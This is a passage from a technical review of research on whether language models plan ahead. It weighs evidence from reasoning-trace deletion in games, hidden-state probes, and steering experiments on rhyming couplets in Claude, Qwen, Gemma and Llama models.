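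But their sorting of paragraphs leaves room for another explanation. "So the centre square is clearly best" mentions only a first move, so it would count as shallow text even if the model reached that verdict by working through several replies. In that case, restoring the sentence also restores the result of the deeper reasoning. The experiment shows that a model doesn't need to reread its long lines of play once it has written the verdict, but those lines may still have affected what the verdict was.

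The small effect of deleting a rejected branch is also consistent with comparison, because a player who compares A with B and prefers A will still choose A if B is removed.

Deletion tests also have more general problems. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step often had little effect, probably because other steps contained the same information. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that models often restate a deleted idea if they are allowed to continue reasoning. Chen and colleagues reduced both problems by deleting whole branches and allowing only 64 tokens for the new answer, but the token limit also prevented the model from reconsidering, as it might have in an ordinary game.

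Resampling is an alternative to deletion. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares many continuations that keep a sentence with many that start just before it. If a model plays move A in 90 of 100 continuations with the sentence, but in only 40 of 100 where it writes something with a different meaning, the sentence probably influences the choice. The same method could help settle the question that deletion leaves open in four-in-a-row. Researchers could resample an imagined reply *before* the model writes its verdict on the move, and check whether the verdict changes.

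Deleting the final decisions did no harm, which fits results from other tasks. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly models favoured each answer as their reasoning progressed. The models typically switched suddenly from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in one step and well before the reasoning ended. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with hardly any loss of accuracy. A model may therefore compare options early in a trace even if the closing paragraphs have no effect on its choice.

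### How far behind people are the models?

The human depth of 4 to 6 and the language-model depth of 1.78 were measured differently. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a search program to people's moves and measured the length of the program's best line. The players' own accounts suggested that they looked less far ahead. The estimate also fell when the researchers let the program stop once its choice was unlikely to change. The language-model figure counts only moves that the model wrote down. A model may look further ahead in its hidden states, and a person thinking aloud may mention only a move or two.

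Depth also accounts for only part of human skill at this game. In one experiment, players gained about 90 points over five sessions on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Beginners may be a fairer comparison for models that have had little practice at the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* found that people new to a game don't search deeply.

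Ignoring distant forecasts may be sensible because errors compound along a line of play. A model that predicts each move correctly 80% of the time gets a five-move line right only 33% of the time. If it treats that line as certain, it may play worse than if it judged only the current board. Chen and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they also suggest that transformers may be bad at backing up values through a long text, or that the models may have learned some other rule of thumb. One way to separate these explanations would be to check whether models rely more on deep lines in positions where their predictions are accurate.

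*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that a system that chooses by immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly, even in environments where looking one step ahead would find the best course. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that any particular language model chooses that way.

### Other tasks and newer models

The models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 and the Claude models were included only in the games, because outsiders can't see their full reasoning. So the evidence about written trees comes entirely from models with accessible traces, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and may not apply to today's strongest models.

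Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led its chess leaderboard for language models, well ahead of the previous generation. Google says they use pattern recognition to narrow the search. That may be right, but Google bases it on the models' written reasoning, and reading that reasoning can't establish which parts of it decided the moves.

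The closest thing to a replication is the chess training by Shen and colleagues, where search also grew broader but not deeper. But their models differ from the myopic picture in one respect, because they got better at choosing the best candidate they had considered. A working search, even a shallow one, would be expected to choose by value.

The structure of written reasoning varies by task. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped the reasoning of Qwen3-8B as trees. In the 24 Game, which resembles Countdown with a target of 24, the model tried many short combinations from the same starting point. On PlanBench it wrote a single chain of actions that rarely branched, so it had few alternatives to compare. It also sometimes abandoned lines that could still have led to a solution. When it did return to them, it had typically spent about a fifth of the trace elsewhere. This last result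 is weakly supported, because human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that the method flagged as abandoned too soon.

The text can also affect the choice without being a faithful record of how the model made it. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini explain its moves in endgame puzzles, removed the names of the moves, and asked two other models to guess which move each explanation supported. They did only slightly better than with the board alone. Both were poor guessers, so the test may have missed information that a stronger player would have found. But when another model received an explanation from an unrelated puzzle, it often ranked the correct move lower, so even irrelevant text affected its preferences. In an extreme case from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a chess model discussed moving its king and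 using its rooks, then answered with a pawn move it had never mentioned.

A reasoning trace seems to matter more when the model couldn't easily solve the problem without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When the error was numerical, the model reached a wrong answer about 4% of the time on grade-school problems and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. On the grade-school problems, it mostly ignored the error.

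*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on the most strictly sequential tasks, where each step needs the result of the one before, a transformer's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained to write traces from unrelated problems did no better on long arithmetic problems than a model that wrote no trace. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), however, models trained on search traces from the wrong mazes never wrote a valid trace but could still produce correct plans. They must have worked out their routes in some way that the written search doesn't describe.

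A model sometimes makes its choice before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe on hidden states to predict whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a search engine. In some cases the probe could predict the decision before the model had written its first reasoning token. Steering those states reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the task, and the model often then wrote reasons for the new decision. Choosing whether to call a tool is much simpler than choosing among lines of play, but a model may still weigh both sides in writing after it has decided.

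## What hidden states reveal about text not yet written

A model's hidden states can contain information about text it has not yet written. The probe that predicted tool calls before the model wrote any reasoning was predicting a single yes-or-no decision. Other researchers have tried to predict the next few words, the next paragraph, the final answer and the later moves of a plan from these states.

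Reading hidden states can establish the first of the five signs, that information about a later step is present at an earlier one. Establishing the second, influence, requires an intervention. Reading hidden states can also offer some evidence for the third, that the model represents several alternatives. None of the studies below tests for the other two, comparison by value and control over what to examine.

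What comes next can often be predicted from the text so far, as with loading and driving in the delivery task, so even evidence that hidden states contain information about later text needs careful interpretation.

### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New", and the hidden state at "in" might already contain "York" as well. Their best method copied the hidden state into a separate run of the model, after a short artificial prompt trained to bring out this information. It predicted the token after next with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of word pairs. Hidden states from the middle layers gave the best predictions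 of that token, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer.

This result is weaker evidence of look-ahead than it seems. The method supplied the real tokens in between, so the model already had "New" when it had to produce "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident of its next token, and 26% where its confidence was below 30%.

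In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used linear probes to predict upcoming tokens in general text from hidden states alone, in newer models of up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline of word frequencies. The probes were trained on only 1,000 passages, so with more data they might have found some information that far ahead. Similar probes did much better when the model was about to complete a rhyming couplet, but in most of the models the rhyme information they detected had almost no effect on the output.

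### The next paragraph

A paragraph break is a natural place to look for information about longer stretches of text. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tried to reconstruct the paragraph after a break from the hidden states at the break in Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. One method copied the states into a run of the same model with an otherwise blank prompt and let the model generate text. The other trained a linear map from the states to an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and used a separate decoder to turn the embedding into words.

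For comparison, they also gave the model a blank prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. A text-comparison model then scored each reconstruction, with higher scores for those closer in meaning to the original.

| What the reconstruction was based on | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 |
| Hidden states, copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
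| Hidden states, mapped to an embedding | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states therefore provided about as much information as the first five tokens. They provided more about subject matter, with 76% of the embedding-based reconstructions at least in a related field, compared with 51% when the model saw ten tokens. Specific details were much harder to recover. Pochinkov and colleagues describe this as a look-ahead of 5 to 10 tokens, but that figure measures how much information they recovered, and the information was about the whole paragraph.

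The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation than planning. The preceding text already determines much of the next paragraph, so a summary of the preceding text in the hidden states could be enough to recover that paragraph's subject.

The same approach gave weak results for whole documents. The researchers tried to use the hidden states just after the request to recover an outline of everything the model would write. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but the request had already given the model a title and a rough list of topics. Only 24% of the recovered outlines shared even minimal details with the real outline. The model may not have prepared an outline, or it may have stored one in a form that a linear map can't recover.

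Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of unrelated topics. The generated text's average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 for states before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans a paragraph roughly when it reaches it. However, a state copied from the middle of a paragraph will make the model continue that paragraph, so the second topic could already be stored in that state without appearing in the generated text.

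### Whole answers and later moves

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked in a model's hidden states for properties of its entire answer before it had written any of it. Working mainly with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained small networks, called probes, to predict six properties from the hidden states of the prompt. These included the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining itself. In models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real values, and predictions of the other properties all beat guessing. The probes also worked, though less well, on datasets they had not been trained on.

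Some of these properties depend on the question as much as on the answer. A hard mathematics problem takes more steps, and a model is more likely to get a hard medical question wrong, so a probe could predict both the number of steps and whether the answer will be wrong from a hidden state that encodes difficulty. The story task is better evidence because the prompt leaves the answer open. One story began with a car named Dependable, and the model had to add a sentence introducing an animal. It chose a parrot, but a dog or an owl would have fit equally well. However, the model names the animal within a sentence, so this isn't much look-ahead.

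The probes for the animal and for whether an answer would be correct did well at the start of the answer, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret the dip as the model concentrating on local wording. But they had trained the probes on the prompt's hidden states, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information differently once it is writing. They leave open whether any of these representations influence the answer.

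When a task needs a chain of intermediate results, a probe usually can't read the final answer from the hidden states until very late. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed the reasoning traces of Qwen3-32B and of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on their 12 tasks. In one task the model had to say whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted through the list in writing, then exceeded 90% once the model had counted the last digit. On simpler tasks the early hidden states did roughly indicate the answer, which fits the findings of Dong and colleagues.

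Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that models have a short planning horizon. The counting result is good evidence against the idea that the model has the answer from the start and writes the count for show. It is weaker evidence about planning, because counting involves no choice of action. Someone adding up a long column of figures knows from the start what steps to take, but doesn't know the total.

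In an earlier study, *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for actions instead of results. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on Blocksworld tasks of up to six steps, with picking up a block and putting it down counted as separate steps. The sixth step stacks one block on another. At the first step, a linear probe on one of the models predicted which of six coloured blocks would be underneath in that final move, with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy was higher at later steps.

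These figures come from 400 tasks that the model had solved, with 80 held back to test the probe. Men and colleagues also restricted their test tasks to those with a single shortest solution, so the starting position and the goal, which are both in the prompt, determine the sixth step. If the goal is to put the blue block on the red one, "red" is a good guess for the block underneath in the last step. A probe could predict this even if the model had not worked out any of the moves in between.

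### Compressing hidden states into codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models*, the study that compared artificial grammar with path-finding, takes a different approach. It did include probes, but on the grammar they clearly beat guessing only for the next token. The paper also argues that probe scores can mislead because some targets are easier to predict than others. For example, a probe can perfectly predict a quantity that is always zero, even though the hidden states contain no information about it.

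They instead measured how closely the model's processing of the prompt was related to its later decisions, in four steps:

1. Collect the hidden states at every position in the prompt and every layer except the last. For the shorter path-finding task this came to 591,360 numbers per prompt on average.
2. Train an encoder to compress these numbers into one vector, and replace that vector with the nearest of 256 learned vectors. The number of the chosen vector is the prompt's code. A decoder tries to rebuild the original hidden states from it, which pushes the codes to keep the main differences between prompts.
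3. Do the same for the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts each later token, using 64 codes. This state determines the token's probabilities, so its code stands for the model's decision at that point.
4. Count how often each prompt code occurs together with each decision code.

The counts give the mutual information between the two codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

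$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose there were only two prompt codes and two decision codes, all equally common. If each prompt code always came with its own decision code, the mutual information would be 1 bit. It would be 0.53 bits if this pairing held 90% of the time, and zero if it held half the time, because the codes would then be unrelated.

The absolute numbers mean little. With 64 decision codes the result can't exceed 6 bits, and compression discards much of the information in the hidden states. In the shorter path-finding task, the typical error in rebuilding the prompt's hidden states was 75% of their size. The researchers therefore divide every value by the largest in the same experiment and compare values only within that experiment. In tests on artificial data with known relationships, the method ranked stronger and weaker relationships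 correctly.

The compression also means that the method can only show which information is prominent enough to survive in a single code. The original hidden states include those of the first layer, which largely identify the tokens in the prompt. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines the continuation, so the uncompressed states would contain all the information about it in any task.

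### How far the information reaches

The researchers trained small transformers with the same design as the smallest GPT-3 on sentences from the artificial grammar. They gave each model the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence and had it generate the rest. The mutual information between the prompt code and a new token was highest for the first new token and had dropped to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model more than twice the size showed the same rapid decline.

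In path-finding, the prompt lists the links of a graph in random order, and the model writes a route from point 1 to point 2. The shorter routes have two intermediate points and the longer ones have four. On the shorter routes, the prompt code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. On the longer routes, information about the later points stayed comparatively high.

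The researchers suggest that the model works backward from the goal. This is plausible because, in the graphs they built, the goal has only two neighbours, while the start has at least four on the shorter task. The last point before the goal is therefore easier to identify than the first point after the start. If so, the model would be looking ahead by deduction, as in the star graphs.

They also trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which should encourage preparation. This training made little difference to the grammar results. On longer routes, it spread the information slightly more evenly over the points, and the share of routes solved rose from 60% to 85%.

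The experiment on ordinary text instead measured which earlier parts of the computation are most informative about the next token. In an eight-layer model trained on web pages, these were the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens. Most of the information within those 16 tokens came from the final position, and text before them still contributed some. These results describe how the model uses its earlier computation, so they don't establish a planning horizon for ordinary writing.

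### Information about a path the model doesn't take

Each path-finding graph had two correct routes, which made it possible to look for the third sign. One of the examples contains these routes:

- 1 → 11 → 8 → 2, which is correct
- 1 → 17 → 13 → 2, which is also correct
- 1 → 23 → 7 → 9, a decoy that never reaches the goal

The researchers tested whether the model's hidden states contain information about the second correct route when the model writes the first. Using only graphs that the model had solved, they measured the mutual information between the prompt code and the unused correct route, then divided it by the mutual information between the prompt code and a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt code is more informative about the unused correct route than about the decoy.

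| Training | Ratio, short routes | Solved | Ratio, long routes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, and shared points can't explain this because the routes meet only at their ends. The drop from short to long routes is harder to interpret because the researchers gave each short route a code as a whole, but measured each point on the long routes separately and took the average.

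They describe the result as awareness of branches, but uncertainty about the next token could produce it too. During training, either correct route counts as correct. If both are equally common, a well-trained model should give 11 and 17 about the same probability as the first point after the start. Its hidden states must then contain information about 17 even when it writes 11. The model could do this without following the second route to 13 or assessing where it leads. Averaging over the points of a long route doesn't help separate the two explanations, because it mixes the first point, where this uncertainty would appear, with the later ones.

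A high ratio also does not show that the model compared its options. The two correct routes are equally long and equally good, so there is no reason to prefer either. The decoy is the option a search would have to reject. A model that followed the decoy and discarded it after finding that it missed the goal might well retain information about it, which would lower the ratio. A model that traced back from the goal would never encounter the decoy and could score higher.

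Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, found similar evidence in written reasoning. They had Llama 3.2 3B work through multiple-choice mathematics problems, restarted it many times from each token, and recorded how often it reached each answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict these frequencies from the hidden state at that token. The probe's average error was 0.11, where zero is perfect, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

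To check how much of this information came from the text alone, Zur and colleagues had another model, Gemma 2 2B, read the same reasoning and trained a probe on its hidden states. The error was 0.19, so most of the information about Llama's possible answers was available from the text. The remaining difference may reflect something specific to Llama's processing, or Gemma may be worse at reading mathematics. The study covered only ten problems. Zur and colleagues conclude that the model implicitly represents the possible paths. However, the probe recovers how likely each answer is, and a model can be 70% likely to give a wrong answer without ever having compared it with the right one.

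## Changing a planned word inside a language model

Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether a model uses the information its hidden states contain about later text. The second line has to end on a word that rhymes and makes sense, and the model must produce several other words first. It could improvise, starting the line in any sensible way and finding a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could plan, choosing the last word early and writing towards it.

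### "Rabbit" before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers, who work at Anthropic, expected the model to improvise.

They looked inside the model with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLPs. The transcoder has 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyming sound, and researchers label it by reading the passages that activate it most. They then traced which features had raised the score of "rabbit", and which earlier features had strengthened those. This produced a diagram called an attribution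 graph. The graph describes a model in which the transcoder replaces the MLPs, which only approximates Claude, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

For the carrot couplet, the graph runs roughly like this:

1. At the end of "grab it", Claude activates features for the sound that the next line has to match.
2. At the line break, before any of the second line exists, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active.
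3. The "rabbit" features activate others that make Claude write "rabbit" at the end of the line.
4. They also activate features for comparisons, which help to produce the word "like" earlier in the line.

This is look-ahead because a word that Claude has not yet written affects its choice of "like", which comes before it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude replaced the comparison with wording that suited the other candidate, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

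In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and "green" became a likely last word only when they injected it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, which opened with a line about moonlight, Claude's second line originally ended in "peaceful night". With "green" injected, it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

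The 70% measures how often Claude follows a plan that researchers have supplied, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude may have improvised the others, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. The researchers also say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are existence proofs. The couplet is strong evidence that Claude can plan a line, but it doesn't show that Claude usually does.

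Anthropic has since repeated the experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then rebuilt a hidden state from both the original and the edited description, and steered Claude with the difference between the two states. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

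These descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so the steering is better evidence than the descriptions alone. The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced clumsy lines. To explain this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt hidden state may be inaccurate.

### Two conditions for a hidden plan

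*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) bases a general definition of latent planning on the couplet study of Claude, which Ameisen also worked on. A model plans for a word in this sense if an internal representation causes the model both to write that word later, beyond the next token (forward planning), and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

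Their simplest test does need backward planning. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" because of a noun it hasn't written yet. In a similar task, there were five dogs and four of them left, so the model has to continue with "is 1" instead of "are 1". They tested five Qwen-3 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

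| Parameters | Writes "an" when it should | Writes "is" when it should |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | rarely or never |
| 4 billion | sometimes | slightly less than half the time |
| 8 billion | more often | always |
| 14 billion | more than 80% of the time | always |

All the models did well when the correct word was "a" or "are", the more common forms. The smaller models could often do the subtraction and still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had the information needed to choose the verb but didn't use it before writing it.

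Hanna and Ameisen then used transcoders to find the features for the planned noun. For an MLP with input $h$, a transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature. To change a feature, the researchers edit $z$ to $z'$ and add $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's real output. Where a model had correctly written "an", they switched off the features for the noun, and "an" became less likely. Where it had failed, they multiplied those features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default and needs a reason to depart from it.

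When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker. The vector for "accountant" must therefore raise the score of "an" largely through other features, such as those for saying "a" or "an", rather than directly. The model may still store "an accountant" as a single phrase, like one long word, rather than planning the noun. That is harder to believe of "is 1 dog left", where the verb depends on a subtraction.

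This is about the shortest look-ahead possible, because only one word comes before the planned one. It also doesn't carry over to every similar task. When models had to choose between *el* and *la* in Spanish, none wrote *la* in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and few had features for the planned noun.

### Longer plans in open models

The Qwen models planned less when writing couplets, although couplets give more opportunity to plan. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Its attribution graphs usually show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Late in that line, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry activate, and the model attends back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyming sound.

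Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line to steer the model towards a new rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their definition of forward planning. They then removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, and had the model complete both sets while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the wording of the steered lines had led up to that rhyme, the model should have completed them with it more often, but it did so about equally often for both sets.

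The test could have missed weak preparation, because the steering was still on and pushed the model towards the new rhyme whatever the line said. There were also hints of planning over short phrases. In a few graphs, a feature for saying "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers injected features like this into the openings of children's stories, larger models more often wrote whole phrases that suited the word, though this remained uncommon.

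Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. They collected first lines from ten rhyme groups, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ing". To steer a model from one group towards another, they took the difference between the groups' average hidden states, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

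Steering counts as successful when the second line ends in the new rhyme. In most models, it succeeded about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. In one example, the unsteered model followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The regeneration measure tests whether the earlier words in a line make its rhyme more likely. One model followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Maar and colleagues would remove the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete the rest. Nothing in the prompt now requires a rhyme with "brick", so if the model still produces one more often than chance, the words "And stood for years, enduring every" must make it more likely. All 23 models scored above chance. The effect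 was about as strong for the new rhyme in lines written under steering as for the original rhyme in ordinary lines.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among the models they tested, including those with only 1 billion parameters. The regeneration result supports a limited version of this claim, but it doesn't show how early the preparation starts. In Gemma2 9B, another Google model, they found two attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. Those heads contributed mostly near the end of the line. Words such as "every" or "golden" can favour a rhyme even if the model wrote the first half of the line without regard to it. The results are closer to those from Qwen than the conclusions suggest, because both are compatible with the model preparing the rhyme over the last few words.

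Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, for instance from "an eye" towards "a heart", and the article shifted in the right direction in all 23 models. Another experiment, on Gemma3 27B, tested whether the model plans the answer or only the word before it. Given a prompt about seven keys, four of them lost, the model would normally answer "there are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of its answers and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number by some means other than the verb. This was one of the prompts where steering worked best, and on most others it seldom changed the number.

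### The same poem, improvised

Gemma-2-2B completes the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes and makes some sense, but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that the model had planned it. They looked for a feature that favours a particular later word. Such a feature counts as evidence of planning only if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later word, and removes that word from the output.

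No feature passed the test. Those that favoured "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word. By then, features for the sound of the rhyme and features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab", both favoured it. A good ending can therefore come from two late cues that happen to favour the same word. One couplet is too little evidence to say that this model never plans, and it couldn't reveal a weak tendency like the one Maar and colleagues measured over thousands of lines.

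Nainani and colleagues then applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. It planned in some and improvised in others, and sometimes switched between the two from one token to the next. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as item 1. When the model wrote the comma after the name of the list, a feature for the "1" it would write eight tokens later was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for the "2" in a formula made the model abandon the formula and write a different kind of program, which was wrong.

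The sorting example may have an explanation other than planning. The task description includes the instruction to sort by the second item, so the feature may represent that instruction rather than the later "1". Suppressing the feature would then remove the model's information about the task. Nainani and colleagues excluded cases where the later word appears in the prompt, but this doesn't rule out prompts that require the word without containing it.

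The version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning also solved the tasks that the tuned version had solved by improvising, but it did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues found that it also planned, but less effectively, so instruction tuning seems to have improved an existing ability.

### Where the model holds the rhyme

In Claude, the rhyme plan is at the line break. Ma and Rui looked for a plan at the same position in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of many sizes. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the final rhyming word much better from the line break than from the first word after it. Ma and Rui then used activation patching to see which positions mattered.

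They started with pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on one line, replaced its hidden states at one position with those from the other line, and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with the other line's last word. The table gives the results for replacing the states at every layer.

| Model | States replaced at the last word | States replaced at the line break |
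|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B seems to use the line break when choosing a rhyme. Patching the last word, one layer at a time, redirects the rhyme in early layers, but around layer 30 this stops working and patching the line break starts to work. The line break's effect peaks at layer 33, with a redirection rate of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78), based on only five pairs of lines.

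The rhyme information reaches the line break through five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none. When Ma and Rui patched all five, passing on only what the heads had read from the last word, 57% of the second lines changed rhyme. This is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

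Of the models Ma and Rui tested, they could steer only Gemma-3-27B at the line break. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma2 9B there, but Ma and Rui didn't test that family. Gemma-3-27B could still plan its rhymes from the last word when Maar and colleagues stopped it from attending to the line break. It did badly only when they blocked both positions.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the Claude result in smaller models. Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a poem that was complete except for its last word and injected a feature for "around" at different positions. The injection had an effect only at the last token of the prompt, directly before the missing word, where it raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. This result is easy to misread because it looks much like the pattern in Claude, but no words were left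 for a plan to influence. In a correction from July 2026, Jacopin reports that the line break has no causal effect in this model or in Llama 3.2 1B.

### Does relying on the earlier rhyme word count as planning?

Most of the open models retrieve their rhyme from the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues treat the steerable information at that word as a plan, while Ma and Rui examine whether a plan forms at the line break. But the position of the information doesn't determine whether the model is planning.

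Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "light" and the second in "the peaceful night". A writer who improvises chooses "peaceful" because it suits the scene, and only then looks back at "light" to find the rhyme "night". A writer who plans looks back at "light" before choosing "peaceful". Both use "light" to find the rhyme, so changing it would change the rhyme in either case, just as editing the prompt would. Successful steering at the last word of the first line therefore can't distinguish planning from improvising.

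The handoff in Gemma-3-27B can't distinguish planning from improvising either. The five heads copy information about a word already in the prompt to a token just after it, and a model that improvises could use the copy as easily as the original. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end of the line, so their figure of 0.63 doesn't measure any effect on the words in between. The handoff is therefore not evidence that Gemma-3-27B plans more than Qwen3-32B, though it may.

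The model is looking ahead if the rhyme helps it choose earlier words because they lead to a suitable ending, wherever it got the information, but it is improvising if the rhyme affects only the last word. The sound of "light" comes from earlier text, but the rules of a couplet require a later word to match it, much as the delivery truck's goal requires it to end up in London. Working towards that requirement is look-ahead by deduction from a goal.

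By this standard, the regeneration measure is the best evidence from the open models. It suggests that these models look ahead when they rhyme, probably over a short phrase. The evidence from Claude is stronger for the couplets it covers, because "rabbit" is a specific word that the prompt doesn't contain and it affects the structure of the line. Open models are harder to steer towards a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to make two of them end a line with "light" or "night", and the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a particular word may emerge in larger models.

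### Two candidate words

Claude had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering multiple possibilities. If that description is right, "habit" might be a counterfactual option, represented and assessed but not taken.

"Habit" seems to be more than a mere association. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led to "habit", so it could have followed either candidate. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that hidden states retain information about unused correct paths. The "habit" result is better evidence of alternatives because Claude used the second candidate when the first was suppressed.

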